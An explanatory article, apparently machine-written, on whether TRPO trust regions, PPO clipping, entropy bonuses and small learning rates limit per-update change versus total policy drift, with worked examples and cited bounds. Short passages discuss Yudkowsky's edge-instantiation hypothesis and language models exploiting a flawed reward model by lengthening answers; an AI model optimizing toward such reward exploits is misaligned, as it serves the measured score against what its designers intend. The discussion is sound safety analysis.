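# Do trust regions, clipping, entropy bonuses and small learning rates limit how far reinforcement learning optimizes?

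## What is being limited when a policy is updated?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is updated to earn more reward in the future. The system chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. For a language model, the actions are tokens (word fragments), and the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

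Policy optimization improves the policy directly, beginning from a starting policy. For a language model, this is the network produced by pretraining or supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers). Training then repeats a round called an update, in which an algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy that produced the data for an update is called the previous policy, so it changes every round, while the starting policy stays fixed.

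Engineers commonly use four devices in this loop to keep each update small or keep the policy's choices varied: the trust region in the TRPO algorithm, the clipping rule in its successor PPO, the entropy bonus, and a small learning rate. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as the de facto standard for language models. Whether these devices also limit how far a whole training run moves a policy depends on what each of them measures.

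### One update, worked through

Suppose a language model answers the question "Why is the sky blue?" in one of three ways. A is true but vague, B is a full explanation, and C is wrong. A grader scores them 0.4, 1 and 0. The model gives A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5.

The advantage of an action is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward in that situation. Here the advantages are −0.1 for A, +0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. Training discourages answer A even though it earns some reward, because it earns less than the policy's average.

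The policy gradient is the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the average reward fastest. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) presents the proof that an algorithm can estimate this direction from samples alone. For each action the policy took, the algorithm finds the direction that would make that action more likely, weights it by the advantage, and averages the results. The learning rate then sets how far the parameters move.

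For simplicity, suppose the model has three parameters, one score per answer, and computes each answer's probability by exponentiating its score and dividing by the sum of all three exponentials. The gradient for each score is then the answer's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.05, +0.15 and −0.10. With a learning rate of 2, the scores change by −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. The resulting probabilities, rounded to two places, are shown below.

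| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.58.

### Why an update has to be small

Putting all the probability on B at once would be safe in this example, because the advantages are exact and the model makes only one choice. It could go wrong in real training, where the advantages are estimated and the model makes many choices.

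The algorithm has data only on the answers that the previous policy gave. A batch of four answers has a 41 percent chance of not including C, in which case it holds no information about C's reward. Most tasks also take many steps, and an early action changes the situations that come later. To estimate how well a new policy would do, the algorithm multiplies each recorded advantage by the probability ratio, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the previous one. The average of these products is the surrogate objective. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that this objective counts each situation as often as the previous policy met it, even though the new policy will meet different ones.

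In a two-step version of the example, the model chooses twice, with the same probabilities both times, and the reward is 1 if exactly one of the choices is B and 0 otherwise. When the probability of B is 0.3, the average reward is 0.42. Raising that probability looks beneficial, largely because 70 percent of the second choices in the data follow something other than B, and in those cases choosing B earns the reward.

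If the update raises the probability of B to 0.4, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.08 and the true gain is 0.06. If it raises the probability to 0.9, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.48, but the true average falls by 0.24 because most second choices now follow a B, and choosing B again loses. The second update is six times as large as the first, and its error is thirty-six times as large (0.72 against 0.02).

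In general, the surrogate and the true reward have the same value and slope at the previous policy, and they diverge as the new policy moves away from it. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues note that a small enough step that improves the surrogate must also improve the true reward, but that this alone does not determine how small the step must be. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the slopes also match for language models, at the policy that generated the text. Qi and colleagues write the true improvement as the surrogate minus an explicit error term, which multiplies the change at one token by the changes at the tokens after it.

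The designers of these limits wanted stable learning. OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* warns that a single bad step can collapse a policy's performance, and the collapsed policy then has to generate the data used to retrain it. PPO was designed to take several gradient steps on each batch, so that less data has to be collected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often produced "destructively large policy updates". They also tested the surrogate objective without any limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. It averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

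Lehmann saw similar collapses in two older algorithms that have no such limit, after letting them reuse each batch five times. With two uses, the policies also collapsed, but later.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for language models. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, they present clipping as a way to keep the new policy close to the one that generated the training text, so that the surrogate stays valid. By stable training they mean that performance rises steadily and the model's internal state doesn't shift abruptly, and they mention in passing that it carries a lower risk of unexpected behaviors. All of these arguments are about how to increase a given reward without destabilizing training, and none addresses a reward that leaves out something its designers care about.

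### Four measures

The **probability ratio** measures how much the probability of a single action has changed. A ratio of 1 means no change. In the example, the ratios range from 0.80 for C to 1.33 for B.

**Total variation distance** compares two whole distributions. It is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of outcomes, and it lies between 0 and 1. For a finite list of actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example, it is ½ × (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.04) = 0.10, which is the probability that moved from A and C to B.

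Qi and colleagues note that total variation distance is half the average of |ratio − 1| over the previous policy's choices. A single ratio can still be a poor guide to that distance. In their example, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. When a token drops from 0.99 to 0.80, almost a fifth of the probability moves, but the ratio is about 0.81.

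**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) also compares whole distributions, but through logarithms:

KL(previous ‖ new) = sum over actions of previous × ln(previous ÷ new)

For the example this is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.44) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.40) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.16), or about 0.022 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plotted for a simulated hopping robot had a similar KL divergence, about 0.02.

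KL divergence differs from an ordinary distance in two ways. Swapping the two policies changes its value, to 0.023 in the example. It also doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so the divergence across two successive updates can exceed the sum of their separate divergences. Total variation distance obeys that rule. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. In the example, these values are 0.010 and 0.011, so the bound is nearly tight.

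**Entropy** measures how spread out a single policy's choices are. It is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. It equals zero when one action is certain, and for three answers it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10 nats, when all are equally likely. In the example, B became a third more likely, but entropy fell only from 1.03 to 1.02 nats. Over a long training run, entropy usually falls because, as OpenAI explains, the update rule encourages the policy to exploit rewards it has already found.

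### Three things a device may limit

With these measures it is possible to separate three quantities that a phrase like "keeping the policy close" tends to run together.

A method can limit three different quantities. The first is the size of a single update, which is the distance from the previous policy to the new one. The second is total drift, the distance from the starting policy to the policy after many updates. Ten updates that each move 0.02 of the probability can cancel out and leave the policy where it began, or they can all move it in the same direction and leave it 0.20 away. The third is the spread of the final policy, which entropy measures. Spread has no fixed relation to drift. If the original policy gave answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and training swapped those of A and C, the entropy would not change. But the total variation distance from the start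 would be 0.30, and the model would now give C, the wrong answer, half of the time.

The four devices address these quantities as follows.

- TRPO's trust region caps the average KL divergence between the previous policy and the new one, so it addresses the size of one update.
- PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push a sampled action's probability ratio outside a band, often 0.8 to 1.2, and it too addresses the size of one update.
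- The entropy bonus adds a term to the objective that favors higher entropy, so it addresses the policy's spread. Its usual purpose is to keep the policy exploring.
- A small learning rate shortens each step in the network's parameters and thereby addresses the size of one update, though only indirectly: Lehmann cautions that even a small change in parameters can change the policy a great deal.

None of the four methods measures how far the policy is from the starting policy. A separate penalty on the KL divergence from a stored reference policy can do that. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* treats this penalty as a term added to the reward.

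### Edge instantiation

Which of these quantities a device limits matters particularly for AI safety. In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesized that, for most goals people might write down or teach to an advanced AI system, the highest-scoring solution is a weird extreme that its designers would reject. One of his examples is an early proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. He argued that the way to get the most smiles is to fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because more faces fit if each is smaller. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every feature the goal leaves unconstrained to an extreme value. On this view, harder optimization makes such solutions more likely even when the goal is worded unambiguously,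 and forbidding one extreme solution tends to produce another.

The hypothesis concerns the *maximum* of a goal, which training need not reach. Yudkowsky lists optimizers that predictably stop short of extremes among the possible solutions, but regards their design as an open problem. Someone with this worry might therefore be interested in trust regions, clipping, entropy bonuses and small learning rates. If each update can shift only a little probability, and only among things the policy already does, training might improve familiar behavior without ever reaching the bizarre optimum. But the small shifts might also all point the same way, in which case enough of them would still take the policy there.

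## What does a TRPO trust region guarantee?

TRPO's trust region comes from a theorem that guarantees a small enough update won't lower the policy's reward. But the guarantee only covers updates much smaller than the ones TRPO makes in practice, and the limit is even smaller when a language model writes long answers.

### Conservative policy iteration

The theorem extends an older result about policy iteration. Policy iteration estimates the value of every action under the current policy, then switches to the highest-valued action in every situation. If the estimates are exact, the switch never makes the policy worse. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) considers what happens when they contain errors.

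Their analysis discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, the weights over an endless episode add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. If the value estimates are wrong by up to *e*, switching to the actions with the highest estimates can lower performance by up to 2γ*e*/(1 − γ). On a scale where performance runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 could lower it by about 0.2.

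Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way:

new policy = (1 − α) × current policy + α × greedy policy

The greedy policy picks the actions that look best, and α is a number between 0 and 1. They proved that performance changes by at least a gain proportional to α minus a penalty that, for small α, grows as α². A small enough α therefore improves performance whenever the greedy policy's actions have a positive advantage on average over the situations the current policy meets, even if they aren't better in every situation.

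The safe α can be very small. If *A* is that average advantage and *R* is the largest possible reward, Kakade and Langford recommend α = (1 − γ)*A*/(4*R*), which guarantees a gain of at least *A*²/(8*R*). With γ = 0.99, *R* = 1 and *A* = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy would follow the greedy one in one choice out of 4,000 on average, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The mixture is awkward for neural networks because every update adds another network to keep and run. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration also has no version that keeps its step-by-step guarantee when a function approximator, such as a neural network, estimates the values.

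### The theorem

Schulman and colleagues removed the need for a mixture. Their theorem holds for any two policies:

return of new policy ≥ surrogate − *C* × largest KL divergence, where *C* = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The return is the expected total of discounted rewards. The surrogate here is the previous policy's return plus the gain predicted from that policy's data. ε is the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any situation. The KL divergence from the previous policy to the new one has a separate value in each situation. The theorem uses the largest value, even if it comes from a situation the policy almost never meets.

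Suppose an algorithm chooses the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. At the previous policy, the KL divergence is zero and the surrogate equals the true return, so the right-hand side equals the true return. The maximum is at least that high, and the chosen policy's true return is at least as high as the maximum, so the return cannot fall. This also holds if the maximization is incomplete, as long as it ends with a higher right-hand side than it started with.

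### Where the penalty comes from

The main proof considers running both policies from the same random numbers. If their total variation distance is at most α in every situation, their choices can be paired so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. As long as they pick the same actions, they meet the same situations and the surrogate is exact. The probability that they have picked different actions at least once by step *t* is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t.

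In any one situation, the new policy's average advantage over the previous one is at most 2αε, because only the choices that differ contribute. The surrogate's error at step *t* is then at most 4αε times the probability that the policies have already parted. Adding up the discounted errors gives

error ≤ 4εγα² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]

The α is squared because an error requires the old and new policies to disagree twice, first in a way that leads to a new situation and then in how they act there. Schulman and colleagues then simplify the expression to 4εγα²/(1 − γ)² and replace α² with the KL divergence, which is never smaller. They also give a second proof, using perturbation theory, that yields the same constant.

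### The numbers

Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01 in their experiments. If ε = 1, *C* is 4 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99)² = 39,600, so the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 is 396.

The gain predicted by the surrogate is much smaller. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √0.005, or about 0.071, when the KL divergence is 0.01. The average advantage in any situation is then at most 0.14, so the total over an effective 100 steps is at most about 14. The table compares the two at several step sizes.

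| Largest KL divergence | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.000013 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 396 |

The theorem can guarantee an improvement only below a KL divergence of about 0.000013, almost 800 times smaller than TRPO's limit. Changing ε would scale the gains and penalties equally, so it would not change this threshold.

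Much of the gap comes from the simplifications at the end of the proof. The unsimplified formula, combined with Pinsker's inequality, gives an error of at most 25 at a KL divergence of 0.01, instead of 396. That is still more than the largest possible gain, which is about 14. This tighter version can guarantee improvement only up to a KL divergence of about 0.0002, one-fiftieth of TRPO's limit. The penalty of 396 is also larger than any loss that could occur. The true change in return is a discounted sum of average advantages, so if the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every situation, the return cannot rise or fall by more than about 14.

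### What the working algorithm changes

Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical *C* would make the steps very small, and they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that works reliably. TRPO therefore maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on the KL divergence. Divergence below the limit isn't penalized, so an update can go all the way to the limit for a very small predicted gain. This gives up the guarantee that the return never falls, because the predicted gain may be smaller than the possible error.

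TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over the situations encountered under the previous policy, because limiting it in every possible situation is impractical. The policy can therefore still change a lot in rare situations. If one situation in a thousand had a KL divergence of 10 and the rest had none, the average would be exactly 0.01. In that one situation, an action that used to be certain could now have a probability of 0.00005. Schulman and colleagues could test a limit on every situation only in a small pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower and the results were similar overall.

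Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a bound that uses the average divergence, to bring the theory closer to the algorithm. For a TRPO update, it guarantees that the return falls by no more than

√(2δ) × γε′/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the KL limit and ε′ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation, measured against the previous policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400ε′. But a discounted sum over an effective 100 steps cannot fall by more than 100ε′ under any update. At TRPO's usual settings, then, the bound gives no protection beyond what is true of every policy change. It would start to do so only with a KL limit below about 0.00005.

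The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them, along with the surrogate and the average KL divergence, from a finite batch. Because of estimation error, which Schulman and colleagues leave out of their proof, an update can look like an improvement on the batch and still lower the true return.

TRPO then has to find a good step in a network with thousands of parameters. It approximates the surrogate by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic formula:

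KL ≈ ½ × (parameter change)ᵀ × *F* × (parameter change)

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly any small change in the parameters affects the policy's probabilities. TRPO uses it to find the direction that gains the most surrogate reward for a given KL divergence. *F* has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to store for a large network. TRPO therefore approximates the direction with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of *F* with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations were enough.

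In the earlier example with three answers, the best direction changes each answer's score in proportion to its advantage. The quadratic formula then allows a step of 0.39 times the advantages, which raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.36. A step at the theorem's limit of 0.000013 would raise it only to 0.302.

The true KL divergence of the larger step is 0.0101, slightly over the limit, because the quadratic formula is only approximate. TRPO's line search corrects errors like this by shortening the full step until the surrogate improves and the average KL divergence on the sampled batch is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy's performance. Conjugate gradient and the line search may still miss the best step within the limit, but this reduces progress more than safety, since the theorem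 doesn't require the best step.

With these changes, the case for TRPO rests on experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and found that TRPO usually improved steadily with little tuning. They compared it with the natural policy gradient, an older method that uses the same Fisher matrix but a fixed step-size coefficient instead of a KL limit. The older method did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. Limiting KL divergence can therefore be a good way to choose step sizes even where the theorem doesn't apply.

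### Small changes add up within one answer

The theorem's penalty grows with the length of the task, because an early choice affects everything after it. Suppose an update changes a language model's next-token distribution by a total variation distance of 0.01 at every token, and the old and new models each write a 1,000-token answer using the same random numbers, as in the proof. The chance that the two answers agree on every token is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

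Whether the difference matters depends on which tokens gained and lost the 1%. If every token were a choice between two equally likely synonyms, and the update changed their probabilities to 51% and 49%, the KL divergence would be 0.0002 per token, which adds up to 0.2 over all 1,000 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole answers would be at most 0.32, which means many answers would be about as likely under either model.

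Suppose the update instead gave a 1% chance, at every token, to a word the model had never used. The KL divergence would be about 0.01 per token, roughly TRPO's usual limit, and 99.996% of the 1,000-token answers would contain the new word. The KL limit would not prevent this, even though the batch would contain no evidence that the word earns reward.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound that weights a change at each token in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token answer, the first token has 999 times the weight of the second-to-last. The paper proposes a stricter limit on changes to early tokens and a budget for the average change accumulated so far in the answer. If the budget is a tenth of the limit for a single token, the error bound is ten times smaller, but it still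 grows with the square of the answer's length.

### Bounds for language models

The original theorem doesn't apply to most language-model training, which uses no discounting. With γ = 1, the denominator (1 − γ)² is zero and the penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derived replacements for answers of a fixed maximum length *T*. The one closest to the TRPO theorem limits the surrogate's error to

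2ξ*T*(*T* − 1) × (largest total variation distance)²

where ξ is the size of the largest possible reward. For the two-step task in the previous section, raising B's probability from 0.3 to 0.4 gives a bound of 0.04, and the true error was 0.02. The bound is quite informative at that length. For 1,000 tokens and a total variation distance of only 0.01 at each, it is about 200, even if the reward only runs from 0 to 1.

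Their other bound replaces the squared maximum with the expected sum of the distances at all the tokens and multiplies that sum by 4ξ, which gives 40 in the 1,000-token case. This bound can limit how much performance falls but can't guarantee a gain, because the surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, or 20 here.

Yingru Li and colleagues examine the same problem in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For an answer of 4,096 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token, the classical bound allows an error of up to 1,677. The bound grows with the square of the length, so for 100 tokens it is about 1.

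They derive several tighter bounds. The first uses Pinsker's inequality. Because KL divergences add up along an answer, the change in the distribution of partial answers grows at most with the square root of their length. The resulting bound on the error grows with *T*^1.5 and is 35 in the example. Another bound uses the KL divergence of the whole answer, which they set at 0.01, and gives 8.2. Adding direct measurements of total variation distance lowers this to 4.1.

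All of these are still above 1, the largest possible reward, so none of them guarantees an improvement in the example. The *T*^1.5 bound falls below 1 at this length only if no token has a KL divergence above about 0.000003. Li and colleagues nevertheless say their method gives the first "non-vacuous" guarantees for long tasks, meaning guarantees that exclude some possible outcomes. In their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, they make the weaker claim that it "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

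The method, Trust Region Masking, addresses a problem that arises because engineers usually generate answers with one piece of software and train on them with another. Small numerical differences between the two can change a token's probability a great deal. In models that route each token through a few specialized subnetworks, a rounding error can switch the route and change a probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The method computes the exact KL divergence at every token and excludes the whole answer from training if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that discarding only the tokens above the threshold would not be enough, because the error accumulates over the answer.

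They tested the method on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base. With ordinary PPO clipping, the gap between the two pieces of software grew and the model's scores declined, while with masking the gap stayed small and the scores kept rising. The threshold was 0.05, five hundred times the KL divergence in their numerical example, so the result shows that masking stabilizes training but not that the improvement bound held.

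Li and colleagues also note that the guarantee applies only if the KL divergence is below the threshold in every situation the model could reach, in which case masking removes nothing. They see masking as useful for checking that condition and for keeping unreliable answers out of the gradient, and they recommend monitoring whether the share of accepted answers stays above 70%. Longer answers are more likely to be rejected because they have more tokens that could cross the threshold.

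### Which reward, and from which starting point?

Even with exact advantages and steps small enough for the theorem to apply, the guarantee covers only the return used in training, whatever the reward measures. If a system were rewarded for the number of smiles it produced, as in Yudkowsky's example, no update would lower the expected number of smiles, whether they came from happier people or from microscopic smiling faces.

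The guarantee also applies to each update separately. Schulman and colleagues show that each policy in the sequence has a return at least as high as the one before it. The KL divergence at each step is measured from the latest policy, so the starting policy doesn't appear in the formula after the first update. The theorem therefore doesn't limit total drift from the starting policy. A later section works out how far many such steps can go.

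Kakade and Langford wanted their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, to optimize far. They proved that it stops at an approximately optimal policy after a limited number of updates, and that how close this policy is to optimal depends on how well the algorithm can find greedy policies. In the example above, each update gained at least 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an average advantage of 0.1 remained available at every update, performance would reach its maximum within 800 updates.

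## What does PPO's clipping stop, and what does it let through?

Once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, usually 20 percent, PPO's clipping stops the training sample with that action from pushing the probability further. Other samples can still change it, and clipping does not move it back toward its earlier value. In well-tuned runs the average change per update stays small, but the probabilities of some actions change by several times the clipping limit.

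### The clipped objective

TRPO maximizes the surrogate objective under a separate limit on KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues built a limit into PPO's objective itself, so that ordinary gradient steps would be enough. Each sample contributes

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio) × advantage)

The clip function leaves a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε unchanged and moves any other ratio to the nearer end of that range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. This ε is a hyperparameter and is unrelated to the ε in TRPO's theorem.

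In the earlier example with three answers, B began with a probability of 0.30 and an advantage of +0.5. As B's ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, its contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Above a ratio of 1.2, the clipped term is the smaller of the two and stays at 0.6, so B's samples stop raising its probability once it reaches 0.36. Answer C has an advantage of −0.5, and its samples stop lowering its probability once it has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16.

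The minimum matters when a ratio has left the range in the wrong direction. If B's ratio had fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term (0.35) would be smaller than the clipped one (0.40), so the gradient would still push B's probability back up. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested clipping without the minimum, which removes this correction, and it performed extremely badly.

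| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability |

Once clipping removes a sample's gradient, moving its ratio further past the limit doesn't change its contribution to the objective. Suppose PPO takes many small gradient steps on the three answers. B's samples stop contributing a gradient when B's probability reaches 0.36, but the samples of A and C keep lowering those answers' probabilities until they reach 0.40 and 0.16, which leaves 0.44 for B. B is then 1.47 times as likely as before the update, and the KL divergence of the update is 0.041, four times the limit in the TRPO experiments. Small steps stop at this point only because the clipped objective becomes flat there.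 A model that always answered B would get exactly the same value from the objective.

### Clipping and KL penalties

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with several alternatives on the same seven robotics tasks, with three training runs on each. Clipping with ε = 0.2 had the best average score, 0.82, against −0.39 for the surrogate without any limit. A narrower range (ε = 0.1) scored 0.76 and a wider one (ε = 0.3) scored 0.70. They also tried subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the previous policy. The best penalty with a fixed strength scored 0.72, and the best one whose strength was adjusted after each update toward a target divergence scored 0.74.

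These scores measure reward, so they show that clipping helped learning but not how far each update moved the policy. Wang and colleagues later measured both reward and policy change on similar tasks. When they widened the clipping range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew considerably, and training failed on every task.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proved that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero for any sample that still has a gradient under clipping. For the rest, it equals minus the ratio times the advantage, which cancels the sample's gradient. Clipping and this per-sample penalty therefore reached the same final reward, 2,193, on a four-legged robot task. Ordinary penalties, which use one coefficient for the whole batch, reached only 16 (fixed) and 159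 (adaptive) on that task, though they did about as well as clipping on several easier ones.

This equivalence doesn't mean that clipping limits KL divergence. An ordinary penalty has a positive coefficient and grows with the divergence, so it can outweigh the gain from moving further. The coefficient in the proof only cancels a gradient that would otherwise push the policy further. It is negative for a well-rewarded action. For example, B's coefficient would be −0.67 at a ratio of 1.33.

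### The first gradient step

When PPO starts on a new batch, the new policy is identical to the previous one, so every ratio is 1. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first gradient step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the steepness of the objective and on the optimizer.

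In the three-answer example, one step with a learning rate of 2 raises B's ratio to 1.33. With a learning rate of 20, the same step would raise B's probability from 0.30 to 0.97. All three answers would then be in their flat regions, so further gradient steps on the same batch would not bring B back down.

Clipping can therefore act only if the algorithm takes more than one gradient step per batch. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, takes 16, so clipping can affect the last 15. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) note in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* that with a single step, their method is equivalent to GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They also found that two widely used libraries divide batches differently, so with the same recipe, clipping may act in one but not the other. When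 clipping can't act, the learning rate and other optimizer settings have to keep the step small.

In language-model training, however, numerical noise can cause clipping to remove samples at the first step, before any training on the batch. This can happen if an algorithm compares probabilities from the program that writes the answers with those from the program that trains on them, because the numerical differences described earlier can move a ratio away from 1. Qi and colleagues measured these differences in a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratios of rare tokens were highly volatile.

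### Pushes from other samples

All the samples in a batch share one network, so a step taken for one sample also changes the probabilities of others. Wang and colleagues proved that a small step will move an out-of-range ratio further out if the gradient of the whole batch points in the same direction as that sample's gradient did before it was clipped. They suggest this happens because samples resemble one another, or because the optimizer carries momentum from earlier steps. In a check of a million samples, the condition held in 25 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the task.

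The ratios they measured fit this explanation. On three of their robotics tasks, more than 30 percent of the ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. On every task the largest ratio exceeded 4, although the upper limit of the range was 1.2.

Other parts of the distribution can change a lot even when the sampled action's ratio stays inside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions, limiting the ratio of one sampled action does not bound the KL divergence. If B kept its probability of 0.30 while C fell from 0.20 to one in a million and A gained the difference, B's ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence would be about 2.3 nats.

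In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this an extreme case, because it involves a single sample and a real batch would probably include A and C too. Over a large batch, keeping every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would keep the average total variation distance below about 0.1. That would be a useful limit, but clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay in that range.

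### Pulling the ratio back

Several methods replace the flat region of PPO's clipped objective with a slope that pushes the policy back toward the allowed range. Wang and colleagues' Truly PPO adds a KL penalty once the divergence between the old and new policies at a state exceeds a threshold. On two robotics tasks, it reached the target reward in roughly 50 to 60 percent of the time steps PPO needed.

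Xie and colleagues use a quadratic penalty:

ratio × advantage − |advantage| / (2ε) × (ratio − 1)²

For a sample with a positive advantage, this expression is highest at a ratio of 1 + ε and declines on either side. With ε = 0.2, B's contribution would peak at 0.55. It would fall to −5.1 if the model always answered B, so that model no longer gets the same value as one that stops near the limit. But the penalty has zero slope at a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the first gradient step.

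Çağatan and colleagues adapted this objective to language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on math problems and reused each batch up to 16 times. GRPO became unstable at about 8 uses per batch and collapsed in most configurations at 16, even though clipping was active throughout. The quadratic penalty stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Such training often makes answers longer because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. In a comparison judged by another AI model, the win rates were similar, at 17 percent for the quadratic penalty and 18 percent for a clipped method. Adjusted for length, they were 11 percent for the penalty and 7 percent for the clipped method. The clipped method also reduced scores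 on general benchmarks by 12 to 16 percent, compared with 4 to 5 percent for the penalty.

This suggests that a stronger limit on each update can reduce exploitation of a flawed reward. But Çağatan and colleagues also report that reward grew more slowly at first with the penalty, so part of the benefit may come from optimizing less in the same amount of training.

### Large ratios with a small average divergence

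Engstrom and colleagues measured how far each policy moved from the previous one under TRPO and two versions of PPO. The standard version had nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards and reducing the learning rate over time. The minimal version kept the clipping but dropped these additions. They trained all three on a simulated humanoid robot, with well-chosen settings, and recorded the largest ratio and the average KL divergence every 25 steps.

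The largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit in both versions of PPO. Yet the average KL divergence in both stayed small compared with a TRPO limit of 0.07. The results were similar on held-out data and in the plots reported for other tasks.

These findings are compatible because the largest ratio comes from a single action, whereas the average KL divergence covers the whole batch. A rare action can also reach a ratio of 4 with little effect on the divergence. For example, if its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004 and the probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.0016.

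Whether clipping kept the average KL divergence small is less clear. The divergence tended to rise over training in the minimal version, but in the standard version, which used the same clipping rule, it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the optimizer and the additions largely determine what kind of trust region PPO has. They also found that the additions affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

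Wang and colleagues found that PPO failed without clipping, or with a much wider clipping range. They disagree with an earlier statement of this view, which held that PPO's performance depends on the additions and not on clipping. The evidence for that statement was that PPO fails without the additions. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that PPO needs both on these tasks. Clipping makes typical updates smaller, but how small they are depends on settings outside the clipped objective.

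### When the network stops distinguishing situations

Updates from other samples do more damage when a network represents different situations in nearly the same way. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They tracked the rank of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its action probabilities. Rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which the layer's activity varies between situations.

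The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robotics setups, and it declined faster when PPO reused each batch more often. In three games and on three of the robots, performance eventually collapsed too. By then most units in the layer were inactive, and the policy gave the same spread-out action probabilities in every situation.

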